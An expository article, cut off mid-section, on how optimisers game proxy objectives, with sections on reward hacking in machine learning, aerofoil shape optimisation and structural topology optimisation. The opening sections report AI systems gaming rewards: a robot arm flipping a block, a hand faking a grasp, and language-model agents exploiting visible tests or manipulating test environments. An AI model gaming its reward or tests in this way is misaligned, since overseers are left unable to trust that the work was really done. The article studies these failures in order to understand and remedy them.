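# How gradient-based optimisers game hand-written objectives and rewards

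## What a gradient-based optimiser does with an imperfect objective

Numerical optimisation uses a computer to find values of adjustable variables that make one chosen number, the objective, as large or as small as possible. The variables might be the coordinates of a wing's surface, the thicknesses of the bars in a bridge or the parameters of a neural network. A gradient-based optimiser computes the direction in which a small change of the variables improves the objective fastest, moves a short way in that direction, and repeats. Engineers have shaped wings this way since the 1970s, and neural network training uses the same procedure.

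The true objective is what the designer wants, but designers can seldom write it out in full. Instead, they write a proxy, a formula or test that stands in for the true objective, and the optimiser works only on the proxy. An evaluator, such as a flow simulator for a wing or a test suite for a computer program, computes the proxy's value for each candidate solution. Gaming means raising that value in a way that does not serve the true objective. AI researchers also call it specification gaming or reward hacking.

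*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm from 2017 that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which also raises the bottom face and is easier than picking the block up and placing it. Engineers know this pattern well. The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) warns that an optimiser tends to exploit any weakness in the formulation or the model, and that the result can be the "right answer to the wrong question". Better algorithms have not eliminated the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many of them cases of gaming, and concludes that large models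 trained on internet data can make the old failures worse.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between ideal, design and revealed specifications. For a robot that moves a mug, the ideal specification is to move it in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification is a formula that penalises slowness and rewards keeping clear of other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. The first two are the true objective and the proxy, and designers often discover the difference between them by watching the robot run.

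*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that people either write proxies by hand or have a model infer them from human feedback. A hand-specified proxy is a formula, rule or test that its author can read, whereas a learned proxy is a second model. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people chose several hundred times which of two videos of a simulated robot looked more like a backflip. The system learned a reward from their choices, so nobody had to define a backflip. Optimisers can game learned proxies too (a simulated hand once placed itself between the camera and an object, so that it only looked like it was grasping), but the errors in these proxies depend on the data and are hard to locate. The errors of a hand-specified proxy are in the formula, or in the program that computes it, before optimisation begins.

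### Three ways to get a gradient

Write $J(x)$ for the proxy and $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ for the variables. The gradient $\nabla J(x)$ is the list of $n$ slopes, one for each variable, and gradient ascent repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\, \nabla J(x_k),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. (To minimise, change the sign.) The true objective appears nowhere in this rule. Whatever the optimiser does for the designer, it does because $J$ happens to slope the right way.

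The simplest way to find the slopes is to nudge each variable and see what happens. The course notes *Introduction to Design Optimization* give the one-sided finite difference:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{J(x_1, \ldots, x_j + \Delta x_j, \ldots, x_n) - J(x_1, \ldots, x_n)}{\Delta x_j}.$$

This takes one evaluation at the current point and one more per variable, or $n+1$ evaluations. If a flow simulation runs for an hour and the wing has 100 variables, each gradient takes 101 hours when the runs go one after another. The method is infeasible for a network with a billion parameters. Its big advantage is that it needs only the evaluator's output values, so the evaluator can be a black box. The choice of $\Delta x_j$ affects both the accuracy of the slope and how much small-scale error gets into it.

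The second way is to differentiate through the computation itself, which gives a first-order estimator. A program, however long, is a chain of elementary operations, each with a known derivative. Reverse-mode differentiation runs the program once, stores the intermediate values, then works backwards from the output with the chain rule. One backward pass yields all $n$ slopes. According to *Computing Derivatives*, a chapter of the same engineering textbook, a pass in practice takes less than two or three times as much computation as the original run, however many variables there are, but the stored values take up memory. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, is this method applied to a network.

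Simulators add a complication. They usually find a state $u$ (the pressure and velocity of the air at each point of a mesh, say) by solving a large system of equations $r(u; x) = 0$, and differentiating through every iteration of the solver is wasteful. The adjoint method avoids it. It solves one linear system for a vector $\psi$,

$$\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial u}\right)^{\!\top} \psi = \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial u}\right)^{\!\top}, \qquad \text{and then} \qquad \frac{dJ}{dx} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x} - \psi^{\top} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}.$$

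The linear system is the same for every variable, so it only has to be solved once. This made it feasible to optimise shapes with very many variables using simulations that take a lot of computation.

*Computing Derivatives* recommends differentiating the equations after their conversion to a mesh, because the gradients then agree with the values that the solver produces. These gradients also reflect the solver's errors, so if a coarse mesh overstates the lift of some odd shape, the exact gradient can point towards that shape.

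Many evaluators have no useful derivative at all. A program passes a test or fails it, and a game awards points in jumps. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, gets round this by making the behaviour random. A policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each output $y$ in a situation $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters. The expected reward is then a smooth function of $\theta$ even where the reward $R$ is not smooth, and its gradient is

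$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

The formula follows from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ and contains no derivative of $R$. In practice, one estimates it by drawing outputs $y_1, \ldots, y_G$ from the policy and averaging the bracket over them, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out for language models. This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE, the basic algorithm built on it, dates from 1992. The estimator is zeroth-order, meaning that it uses only values of the objective at sampled points. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the update makes a sampled run of behaviour more likely if its total reward is positive and less likely if the total is negative.

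So the method reinforces only what the policy actually tries. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as local improvement for this reason: feedback lands where the current model goes, and nowhere else. This matters for gaming, because a loophole that the policy never stumbles on earns it nothing. One might suspect that the protection is only an accident of small samples, and that with enough of them the loophole would start to pull. A simple case suggests otherwise. Give each output its own adjustable score and let probabilities be proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The exact slope for the score of output $y$ is then

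$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - J\bigr),$$

so an output with a probability of one in a million feels at most a millionth of the pull that its reward would suggest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves a result of this kind: even with exact gradients, a wrong reward on outputs that were improbable at the start has a negligible effect on where training ends up.

That result does not help against an exploit that the starting model already produces fairly often. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) took a set of small grid environments, built in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement learning, and adapted them for language models. Further reinforcement learning did not correct the gaming that appeared there, and the study concluded that the usual fixes to exploration may not be enough.

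### Where the error can lie

A proxy can go wrong in three places, and the remedies differ.

The formula may omit something, as with the Lego block, where the reward contained no term for which way up the block was. *Numerical Models and Solvers* (2022), another chapter of the engineering textbook, gives the example of an optimiser that has to reduce the drag of a car without explicit constraints on interior volume or strength. It might flatten the car to zero height. An engineer comparing a dozen designs by hand would never include that one, and so never needs to write the requirement down. The textbook's introduction has a simpler case, in which an optimiser minimises the weight of a structure with no lower bound on thickness. It will arrive at negative thickness, because that gives negative weight.

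The formula may also be right, but the evaluator may check it under too few conditions. Rudner and Toner's account of image classification is an example. The designer wants a model that classifies any image correctly. The objective defines a mistake correctly but counts mistakes on only one set of images, so a model could score perfectly by memorising that set. A program that answers ten test inputs from a stored list fails in the same way.

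Finally, the evaluator may compute the formula wrongly. *Numerical Models and Solvers* divides such errors into modelling errors, where the equations describe the physical system incorrectly, and numerical errors, where rounding, a coarse mesh or a bug makes the solution inaccurate. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed.

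A short University of Utah course page, *Role of a modelling error an optimization problem*, explains why optimisation is so good at finding these errors. A straight line may adequately describe a response within the normal range of a variable $x$, but maximising that line pushes $x$ out of the range. Suppose, for example, that the real response is $x - x^2/10$ and the model is simply $x$. Up to $x = 1$ the model is off by at most 0.1, so it is accurate enough for most purposes. The real response peaks at 2.5, when $x = 5$. An optimiser that follows the model passes this point without slowing down, and at $x = 20$ the model predicts 20 while the real response is −20. Capping $x$ at 2 would prevent this but leave the response at 1.6. The course page therefore rejects arbitrary limits like this one and recommends a better model. An error that would hardly matter in a random sample of designs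 matters a great deal in optimisation, because the optimiser moves towards designs that the evaluator scores too highly.

For language models, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly distinguishes neglect of unmeasured qualities, exploitation of visible test cases, manipulation of the environment in which the tests run, and exploitation of learned rewards. It objects to combining them into one rate of reward hacking. Manipulation does not fit neatly under the idea of a faulty evaluator, because the evaluator may have worked perfectly until the model interfered with it.

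Scoring the finished solution again can often tell these cases apart. If the high score disappears when the same formula is computed with a finer mesh or an independent simulator, the error was in the evaluator. If the score collapses under conditions that were not used in the optimisation, the optimisation probably covered too few conditions. If the score stays high in both tests and the designer still dislikes the result, the formula omits something, and more computation will not help.

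### Two quantities and one budget

The smallest example of an omission has two quantities, $a$ and $b$, that share a budget, $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. They might be the speed and durability of a machine. The true objective is $a + b$, but the proxy includes only $a$.

The optimiser starts at $(0, 1)$, with the whole budget allocated to $b$. The budget confines it to a circle, so one angle $t$ describes its position, with $a = \sin t$ and $b = \cos t$. Along the circle, the proxy's slope is $\cos t$, which stays positive until 90 degrees. The true objective's slope is $\cos t - \sin t$, which is positive before 45 degrees, zero at 45 degrees and negative after that.

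| Angle | Proxy, $a$ | $b$ | True value, $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 22.5° | 0.383 | 0.924 | 1.307 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 67.5° | 0.924 | 0.383 | 1.307 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The proxy rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the true value rises to 1.414 and then falls back to its starting value. With $t$ in radians and $\eta = 0.1$, gradient ascent passes the true optimum on its ninth step. After twenty steps, $a$ has reached 0.97 and $a + b$ has fallen to 1.22. The proxy's values show nothing unusual at the ninth step. Its gains shrink from the beginning, as they do in any healthy optimisation approaching a maximum.

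Without the budget, raising $a$ would always raise $a + b$. On the circle, each small increase in $a$ reduces $b$ by $a/b$ times as much. This reduction is close to zero at the start, but it is larger than the increase in $a$ once $a$ exceeds $b$, so $a + b$ then falls. A more accurate gradient would not help. Finite differences and differentiation would follow the same path up to small errors, and a policy gradient would follow it on average, because they all estimate the slope of $a$ instead of the slope of $a + b$.

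Whether this example counts as gaming depends on the definition. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy far exceeds the true reward for some situation and action. Here the proxy never exceeds the true value at any point on the path, so that definition would exclude the failure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) looks at changes instead, and calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. $a$ fails that test, as it should. Comparing levels is also unreliable because the scale of a hand-written proxy is usually arbitrary.

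A case similar to the circle occurs in reinforcement learning. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and expected reward is a linear function on it. Steepest ascent on the proxy starts in a straight line through the interior, and the true reward rises along that line if the two rewards point less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face it has to turn, and the true reward may then fall. In experiments on small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases, which is common enough to worry about.

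## Aircraft wing sections designed by numerical optimisation, 1974 to the present

A wing section, or aerofoil, is the outline of a wing sliced parallel to the direction of flight. In aerofoil design, the proxy is usually simple, most often the drag at one chosen speed and lift, and the finished outline shows what the optimiser did to lower it. This makes gaming easier to follow here than in most fields.

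### From seven variables to hundreds

Hicks, Murman and Vanderplaats (1974), in *An Assessment of Airfoil Design by Numerical Optimization*, described an aerofoil by a polynomial and used its four or seven coefficients as the variables. Most of their runs minimised drag at 0.8 times the speed of sound (Mach 0.8). At such speeds the air over a wing can become supersonic and then slow abruptly in a shock, which adds drag. Each finite-difference gradient took one flow calculation per variable, and the move that followed took about three more. The optimiser usually finished in fewer than 15 steps, so $n$ variables needed at most about $15n + 45$ calculations. Seven variables needed 150, which took roughly three minutes on the computer they used. A hundred variables would have needed 1,545, even if 15 steps had still been enough.

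Even with only seven variables, the optimiser over-specialised somewhat. The best aerofoil from these runs had almost no shock at the design speed of Mach 0.8, but its drag rose steeply just above that speed. The team added a constraint that drag could rise by no more than 15 counts between Mach 0.80 and 0.81 (a count is 0.0001 of the drag coefficient, which is drag scaled for the size of the wing and the pressure of the oncoming air). At Mach 0.8, the new aerofoil had a weak shock but the same drag as before. Hicks and Vanderplaats, in *Application of Numerical Optimization to the Design of Supercritical Airfoils without Drag-Creep* (1977), similarly limited the drag at a second speed, which doubled the computing time.

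In *Numerical Airfoil Optimization Using a Reduced Number of Design Coordinates* (1976), Vanderplaats and Hicks used fewer variables by mixing four existing aerofoils in adjustable proportions. They reached designs as good as their earlier ones with less than a third of the flow calculations. They also found that polynomial aerofoils tended to be wavy, because small waves hardly changed the calculated flow and so went unpenalised. But the number of variables is only a rough guide to the risk. In one four-variable design, the optimiser exploited the flow model's lack of viscosity, which it had not done in an earlier design with 14 variables.

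The adjoint method removed the cost of extra variables. Jameson (1988), in *Aerodynamic Design via Control Theory*, extended it to compressible flow, which made it suitable for wings that fly near the speed of sound. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, used a different shortcut. The flow solver finds the state of the air, $U$, by Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear system with the matrix $\partial R/\partial U$, where $R = 0$ stands for the flow equations. By the time the solver finishes, it has already factored this matrix, and factoring is the expensive part. The same factors then give the effect of each shape parameter $G_k$ on the flow:

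$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial G_k} = -\left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial U}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial R}{\partial G_k}.$$

Each further parameter requires only one more back-substitution, the last stage of solving a linear system, which takes little computation. Drela could therefore work interactively with hundreds of parameters on a modest workstation. This saved even more computation than the 1974 formula implies, because these optimisations took several steps per parameter. With finite differences, the total computation would have grown roughly with the square of the number of parameters.

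Cheap gradients also changed what the optimiser could build. Drela's parameters were the heights of waves added to the surface of the aerofoil,

$$\Delta n(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\, \frac{1}{k} \sin\!\left(\frac{k\pi s}{s_{\text{side}}}\right),$$

where $\Delta n$ is the outward displacement at distance $s$ along one side and $s_{\text{side}}$ is the length of that side. Wave number $k$ has $k$ humps and hollows, so every added wave allows a smaller feature. A polynomial with seven coefficients can hardly make a small local bump. A sum of forty waves can put one wherever it lowers the drag.

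### A bump for every test condition

Drela had designed the DAE-11 aerofoil by hand in 1987 for the Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. Such an aircraft needs as little drag as possible at its cruising lift, so the first proxy was the drag coefficient at a lift coefficient of 1.25. With 40 parameters and no limits on the shape, the aerofoil soon became very thin and then physically impossible, starting at the trailing edge. Drela expected this and added constraints, which took several attempts to get right:

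- thickness at 33% and at 90% of the distance from front to back
- the angle of the trailing edge
- a rounded leading edge, because otherwise the optimiser made it sharp like a chisel
- the pitching moment (the air's tendency to twist the wing), because the optimiser kept making it more negative, which would have required a heavier structure.

The constrained optimum had 13% less drag than the original. Drela repeated the run with 5, 10, 20 and 40 free parameters, and the drag and the shape both converged, so the optimiser had found at least a local solution to the problem as posed. Drela then computed the drag at other values of lift. Aerofoils with more parameters were worse in practice, because they beat the original over a narrower range of lift. With 40 parameters, that range had shrunk almost to nothing.

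The cause was a bump on the surface. At low speeds, the smooth layer of air next to the wing can separate from it, become turbulent and reattach further back, enclosing a bubble of slow air. The mixing where the flow reattaches causes drag. The optimiser had raised the surface just enough to fill the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump while still smooth and formed a larger bubble than it would have without the bump. At higher lift, the flow became turbulent well ahead of the bump, friction rose quickly and the wing soon stalled.

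In the terms of the previous section, the evaluator covered too few conditions. The obvious remedy is multipoint optimisation, which tests more of them. Drela replaced the proxy with a weighted sum of one third of the drag at a lift coefficient of 1.0 and two thirds of the drag at 1.5, the two ends of the expected range. The resulting aerofoil had two bumps, one where the bubble formed at each sampled lift coefficient. Its drag was low at those two values and higher between them. Overall, the aerofoil was still worse than the hand-made DAE-11, though by less than before.

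Optimising the aerofoil at six lift coefficients, from 0.8 to 1.6, produced six bumps on its surface. At each sampled value, one bump just reached the separated layer of air and let it reattach with little mixing. Halfway between two sampled values, the air reattached in a valley between bumps and lost energy there. The dips in the drag curve were now much shallower. If denser sampling had removed the bumps, the aerofoil might have been slightly better than the original over the lower part of the lift range. Drela doubted that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen this solution. The aerofoil also had a hollow in its upper surface and a strongly curved trailing edge, both hard to make with the building methods of human-powered aircraft. The proxy still omitted ease of construction, so the optimisation would have needed another round of constraints.

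### The same pattern near the speed of sound

Drela's second case was the RAE-2822, a well-known aerofoil, at Mach 0.74 and a fixed lift. Drela first fixed the thickness at a single position as a proxy for the wing's structural requirements. The optimiser cut the drag by 40% and kept that thickness, but it thinned the wing around that position, where an airliner needs room for a wide load-bearing box. Drela then replaced the constraint with one on the average strain in the box under bending. This kept the box thick, but the optimiser made a deep hollow in the lower surface in front of the box, which might not be practical either.

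With the better constraint, drag at Mach 0.74 fell by 37% and the shock disappeared, but most of the gain existed only near that speed. The optimiser had put a slight bump halfway along the upper surface, which slowed the air gradually instead of through a shock. At lower speeds, the flattened surface ahead of the bump produced a strong shock, and drag was considerably higher than for the original aerofoil. Above Mach 0.74, the air accelerated over the bump and drag rose rapidly.

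Optimising at two speeds produced two bumps on the wing section, and optimising at four speeds produced four. The four-speed section was still an attractive improvement on the original, apart from the hollow, a thin trailing edge and a larger pitching moment. Its bumps were so slight that the upper surface looked smooth, and only a plot of the pressure waves showed them clearly. Adding conditions helped in both cases, but much more in this one. The physics probably explains the difference, since the bumps that control a shock were much gentler than those that fill a separation bubble.

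From these results, Drela conjectured that the number of sampled conditions needed to produce a smooth shape is proportional to the number of design parameters. More parameters allow smaller features, and only more closely spaced conditions prevent those features from improving the objective.

### Why the number of conditions matters

Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, proved a precise version of the conjecture. Let $f(D, M)$ be the drag of a shape $D$ at speed $M$, with the wing's angle always adjusted to give the required lift. The shape has $m$ free variables, and the optimiser minimises a weighted sum of the drag at $r$ speeds, with positive weights $w_i$. At the optimum, the slopes balance:

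$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} w_i \nabla f(D, M_i) = 0.$$

If $r$ is no larger than $m$, the $r-1$ gradients for the speeds other than the first are fewer than the variables, so some direction $\Delta$ is perpendicular to all of them. By the balance equation, the first gradient is a combination of the others, so $\Delta$ is perpendicular to it too. A small move of length $t$ along $\Delta$ therefore changes the drag at every sampled speed only by an amount of order $t^2$.

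At any unsampled speed where the drag has a nonzero slope along $\Delta$, moving the right way along $\Delta$ reduces the drag by an amount of order $t$. For small $t$ this reduction outweighs all the changes of order $t^2$, so adding this speed to the sum makes the old optimum no longer optimal, whatever the weights. To rule this out, a designer needs at least $m+1$ speeds.

The smallest case has two variables and two speeds. At the optimum, the two gradients must point in exactly opposite directions, so a move perpendicular to them does not change the proxy to first order at either speed. With a third speed, the three gradients can balance while pointing in different directions, and then no direction in the plane is perpendicular to all of them. But Drela's six-point aerofoil had about 90 free parameters and only six conditions, which left at least 85 independent directions in which the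 proxy had no first-order slope at any sampled condition.

The proof shows that $m+1$ speeds are necessary, but not that they are enough. It also shows that a design misses an improvement somewhere, which is a weaker claim than saying that its drag between the sampled speeds is bad. Li and colleagues' experiments illustrate this difference.

### Comparing the remedies

Sampling more conditions is the most direct remedy, but the computation required grows in proportion to their number. The designer also has to choose the conditions and their weights, and Drela found no way to choose either without experience of similar problems. Sampling somewhat beyond the expected operating range seemed to work best.

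A designer can also use fewer parameters, so that the optimiser cannot produce the small features. This may also rule out the best shapes, and nobody knows the right number in advance. Hicks and colleagues got less attractive aerofoils when they went from seven variables to four. Drela pointed out that limits on curvature have much the same effect, and they are just as hard to set. In the 1974 runs, a tight limit left about half of the original drag, while a run without it removed more. In another run, loosening the limit from 4 to 100 made no difference to the final shape.

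Li and colleagues proposed a different way of using a few conditions, called profile optimisation. At each step, the method divides the drag at every sampled speed by its current value, so every ratio starts at 1. It then looks for the smallest change of shape that lowers all these ratios together, by about 5% per step in their experiments. It stops when it can no longer find a worthwhile reduction at all the speeds at once. An ordinary weighted sum can accept higher drag at one speed in return for a larger saving at another, whereas profile optimisation looks only for steps that reduce drag at every sampled speed.

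They tested it with 20 free variables on the NACA-0012, an aerofoil that has a strong shock in the chosen range of Mach 0.7 to 0.8. Sampling three, four or eight speeds gave almost the same smooth aerofoil. They compared the four-speed version with ordinary multipoint optimisation and with a method by Huyse and Lewis that randomly shifts the sampled speeds at every step. The table gives the reduction in drag across 24 speeds in the range.

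| Method, with four speeds | Largest reduction | Smallest reduction | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile optimisation | 82.7% | 1.4% | 69.7% |
| Fixed speeds and weights | 89.4% | 46.2% | 81.1% |
| Randomly shifted speeds | 89.4% | 49.6% | 82.6% |

The fixed-speed aerofoil was over-specialised, with a dip in drag at each of its four speeds, but it had lower drag than the profile-optimised aerofoil across the whole range. Profile optimisation had stopped at a shape that no small change could improve at every speed, although better shapes existed further away. The advantage of profile optimisation is that a designer can interrupt it at any time and still have an improvement over the whole range. Anyone who only wants low drag would do better with randomly shifted speeds. These also avoided the dips, because the optimiser cannot fit bumps to particular speeds if the speeds keep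 changing.

These numbers are consistent with Drela's, because the NACA-0012 left a lot of room for improvement in this range, whereas the DAE-11 was already an expert's design for its task. The flow model also ignored viscosity, so it could not produce the separation bubbles that caused the worst results. With fixed speeds, the dips had not yet appeared at the 25th of about 32 steps. Stopping early would have avoided much of the over-specialisation, which came at the end, after most of the useful improvement.

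Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, argued for changing the objective itself. They drew on Morawetz's theorem that an aerofoil flying without a shock near the speed of sound develops one if its speed changes slightly. Minimising drag at one speed favours these fragile shapes. They therefore maximised a measure of the aircraft's range, speed times lift divided by drag, and let the optimiser vary the speed while total lift stayed fixed. They also added a term for the drag that a real wing incurs by producing lift. Without this term, the optimum was still free of shocks. When the term was large enough, the optimum had a weak shock but a higher speed, and the resulting aerofoils had less drag than the original at every speed tested. This method takes no more computation than optimising for one condition.

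Their comparison with ordinary drag minimisation is less convincing. In their units, total lift is the squared Mach number times the lift coefficient. They minimised drag at conditions where this was at most 0.315, but compared the aerofoils at values from 0.35 to 0.5. They therefore compared each range-optimised aerofoil at its design lift, while the drag-minimised ones had to produce more lift than they were designed for. Optimising for range is still a good idea, because it adds a missing part of the true objective to the proxy instead of testing the same incomplete proxy more often.

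### Current practice

Designers now mostly optimise for a few flight conditions under many geometric constraints. In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, Lyu, Kenway and Martins (2015) optimised a complete wing, similar in size to that of a Boeing 777, with 720 shape variables. Computing a gradient with their adjoint solver took less computation than one flow calculation. At a single cruising condition, the optimisation reduced drag by 8.5%, from 199.7 to 182.8 counts.

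The optimiser also made the outer part of the wing very thin, with a sharp leading edge, because the single-condition problem did not penalise this. Air separates more easily from a sharp leading edge when the wing meets it at a different angle. The constraints allowed the thickness at any point to fall to a quarter of its original value. When Lyu and colleagues instead required at least the original thickness everywhere, drag was five counts higher, but the lighter structure that a thicker wing allows would probably have made up for this.

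In the multipoint version, the designers averaged the drag over five conditions: normal cruise, 10% more and less lift, and a Mach number 0.01 higher and lower. Drag at normal cruise rose by about two counts, but the wing stayed within 1% of its best performance over a wider range of speeds and lifts. The leading edge became less sharp, and the designers noted that improving it further would require a low-speed condition.

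Five conditions are far fewer than the roughly 700 that the proof by Li and colleagues would require for this many variables. Running that many would be impractical, since each condition needs its own flow and gradient calculations at every step, and the single-condition run had already taken about 21,000 processor-hours. The danger is somewhat smaller than the number of variables suggests, however, because they were spread over 15 sections of the wing, with 24 on each surface of a section, and 750 thickness constraints limited them further. Lyu and colleagues also found that using 192 variables instead of 720 added only 0.6 counts of drag, while using 18 added 5.4. So a designer can remove most of the variables with little increase in drag, though they made this comparison only at the single cruising condition and did not check whether the simpler wings performed better at others.

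Recent work has also questioned whether designers need gradients at all. *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan, 2025) compared four gradient-based methods with three that use only the values of the objective, on two aerofoils and a wing with up to 32 variables. On the simplest problem, most of the gradient-based methods converged quickly. On the RAE-2822 with viscous flow, the derivative-free methods reached lower drag, while two of the gradient-based methods stopped early with little improvement, partly because the adjoint solver did not always converge fully and so gave unreliable gradients. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next design, did especially well for the number of flow calculations it used.

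This is good evidence that designers can do without an adjoint solver on problems of moderate size. It does not show that derivative-free methods resist gaming, because Plaban and colleagues optimised each shape for one flight condition and did not report its drag at others. Poole and colleagues' results suggest that these methods do not resist it. Their optimiser used a swarm method, which moves a population of candidate designs around without computing gradients. When they gave it the usual proxy, drag at a single speed, it produced a shock-free aerofoil of the kind Morawetz had proved fragile.

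## Load-bearing structures and the checkerboard error, 1988 to the present

Engineers used to optimise load-bearing structures the way an aerofoil optimiser works, by moving the outline of an existing body. Moving a boundary does not open a new hole, so they had to decide in advance how many holes a bracket or beam would have. Bendsøe and Kikuchi (1988), in *Generating optimal topologies in structural design using a homogenization method*, started instead from a block of space with fixed loads and supports, and let the optimiser set the amount of material at every point. Holes appear wherever that amount falls to zero. Engineers now use this method, called topology optimisation, widely in the early stages of design.

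### A fixed amount of material in a fixed block

The usual proxy is compliance, the load multiplied by the distance that the loaded points move. A stiff structure moves little, so low compliance is good. The evaluator is the finite element method, which divides the block into small elements, often squares. It computes the displacement at a few points of each element, called nodes, and interpolates between them. The simplest square element has four nodes, one at each corner.

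Every element $e$ has a density $\rho_e$ between almost 0 (void) and 1 (solid). The most popular formulation is

$$\min_{\rho}\; C = F^{\top}U \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(\rho)\,U = F, \quad \sum_e v_e \rho_e \le V, \quad K(\rho) = \sum_e \rho_e^{\,p} K_e .$$

Here $F$ is the load, $U$ the displacements of the nodes, $K_e$ the stiffness of element $e$ when solid, $v_e$ its volume and $V$ the total amount of material allowed. The exponent $p$ discourages intermediate densities, which appear grey in pictures of the design. With the common choice $p = 3$, a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but supplies only an eighth of the stiffness.

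The gradient takes almost no extra computation. For compliance, the adjoint vector is $U$ itself, so there is no second system to solve:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \rho_e} = -p\,\rho_e^{\,p-1}\, U^{\top} K_e\, U .$$

### Why a checkerboard looks stiff

Without precautions, this method often produces regions where solid and void elements alternate in a checkerboard pattern. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) recounts that researchers once thought these regions were some sort of optimal microstructure. Díaz and Sigmund (1995) and Jog and Haber (1996) then showed that the pattern came from bad modelling of its stiffness.

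To see the mistake, take a large checkerboard of four-node elements, with stiffness 1 in the solid squares and 0 in the voids, and stretch it. Suppose that every element takes the same strain. A uniformly strained solid element then pulls on its four corner nodes, and its pulls on opposite corners are equal and opposite. Exactly two solid elements meet at each node of the checkerboard, and they meet diagonally: the node is the top right corner of one and the bottom left corner of the other, or the mirror image of this. Their pulls cancel. Every node is in balance, so constant strain is the solution that the evaluator finds. Half of the elements then resist fully and the other half not at all, which gives

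$$E_{\text{apparent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 0.5 .$$

This average is the highest stiffness that any mixture of half solid and half void could have. In the exact equations, a fine checkerboard with true voids has no stiffness, because its solid squares touch only at points and a force through a point causes unlimited displacement. Four-node elements cannot represent the sharp local deformation around these points, so they overestimate the stiffness. Nine-node elements can deform in more ways, so they overestimate it less.

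An even grey at half density uses the same amount of material as a checkerboard but has a stiffness of $0.5^3 = 0.125$, so rearranging it into a checkerboard appears to make it four times as stiff. With $p = 1$ the two would appear equally stiff. The exponent that was supposed to give clear designs therefore increases the apparent benefit of exploiting the evaluator's error. More accurate elements do not fully remove this advantage. Sigmund and Petersson report that elements with eight or nine nodes reliably prevent checkerboards only when $p$ is small enough, below 2.29 in one example, which excludes the common choice of 3.

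In this case the objective matched the designer's goal of a stiff structure, but the evaluator overestimated the stiffness of one pattern.

Some commercial programs automatically smooth the picture of the finished design. Sigmund and Petersson advise against relying on the smoothing because it ignores the underlying problem. It removes the checkerboard from the picture, but the optimiser has still placed the material according to a false stiffness.

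### Finer meshes, finer structures

Better elements do not stop the design from depending on the mesh. When Sigmund and Petersson divided the same beam into 5,400 elements instead of 600, the optimiser produced a much more detailed structure, although a finer mesh should only have given a sharper picture of the same one. *Multimaterial topology optimization using SIMP, DMO and gSF* (2026) shows that this problem is separate from checkerboarding. It uses hexagonal elements, which meet along whole edges instead of at single corners. These suppress checkerboards, but the designs still change with the mesh.

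This happens because more holes, with the same total amount of material, generally make a structure stiffer. For any design there is usually a finer and better one, so the problem has no solution, just as there is no smallest positive number. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. The ever better designs approach a material full of infinitely small holes, which is no longer an arrangement of solid and void. On a computer, holes can't be smaller than the elements of the mesh, so the program always returns an answer, but a different mesh would give a different one.

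The finer structures really are stiffer, so the evaluation is correct in this case, but the formula omits the difficulty of making them. Recomputing the compliance on a much finer mesh would therefore reveal the error in a checkerboard's computed stiffness but confirm the compliance computed for a beam with hundreds of thin bars.

Bendsøe and Kikuchi knew that the problem lacked a solution, partly from earlier work by Cheng and Olhoff on plates, so they allowed perforated composites as a material. This relaxation gives the problem a solution, but often one with large perforated regions that are hard to manufacture. Most engineers want only solid and void, so they restrict the designs instead.

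### Filters

The oldest widely used restriction is the sensitivity filter, which Sigmund proposed in 1994 and later extended to remove mesh dependence. It leaves the compliance alone and changes the slopes that the optimiser receives:

$$\widehat{\frac{\partial C}{\partial \rho_k}} = \frac{1}{\rho_k \sum_i H_{ki}} \sum_i H_{ki}\, \rho_i \frac{\partial C}{\partial \rho_i}, \qquad H_{ki} = \max\bigl(0,\; r - \operatorname{dist}(k,i)\bigr).$$

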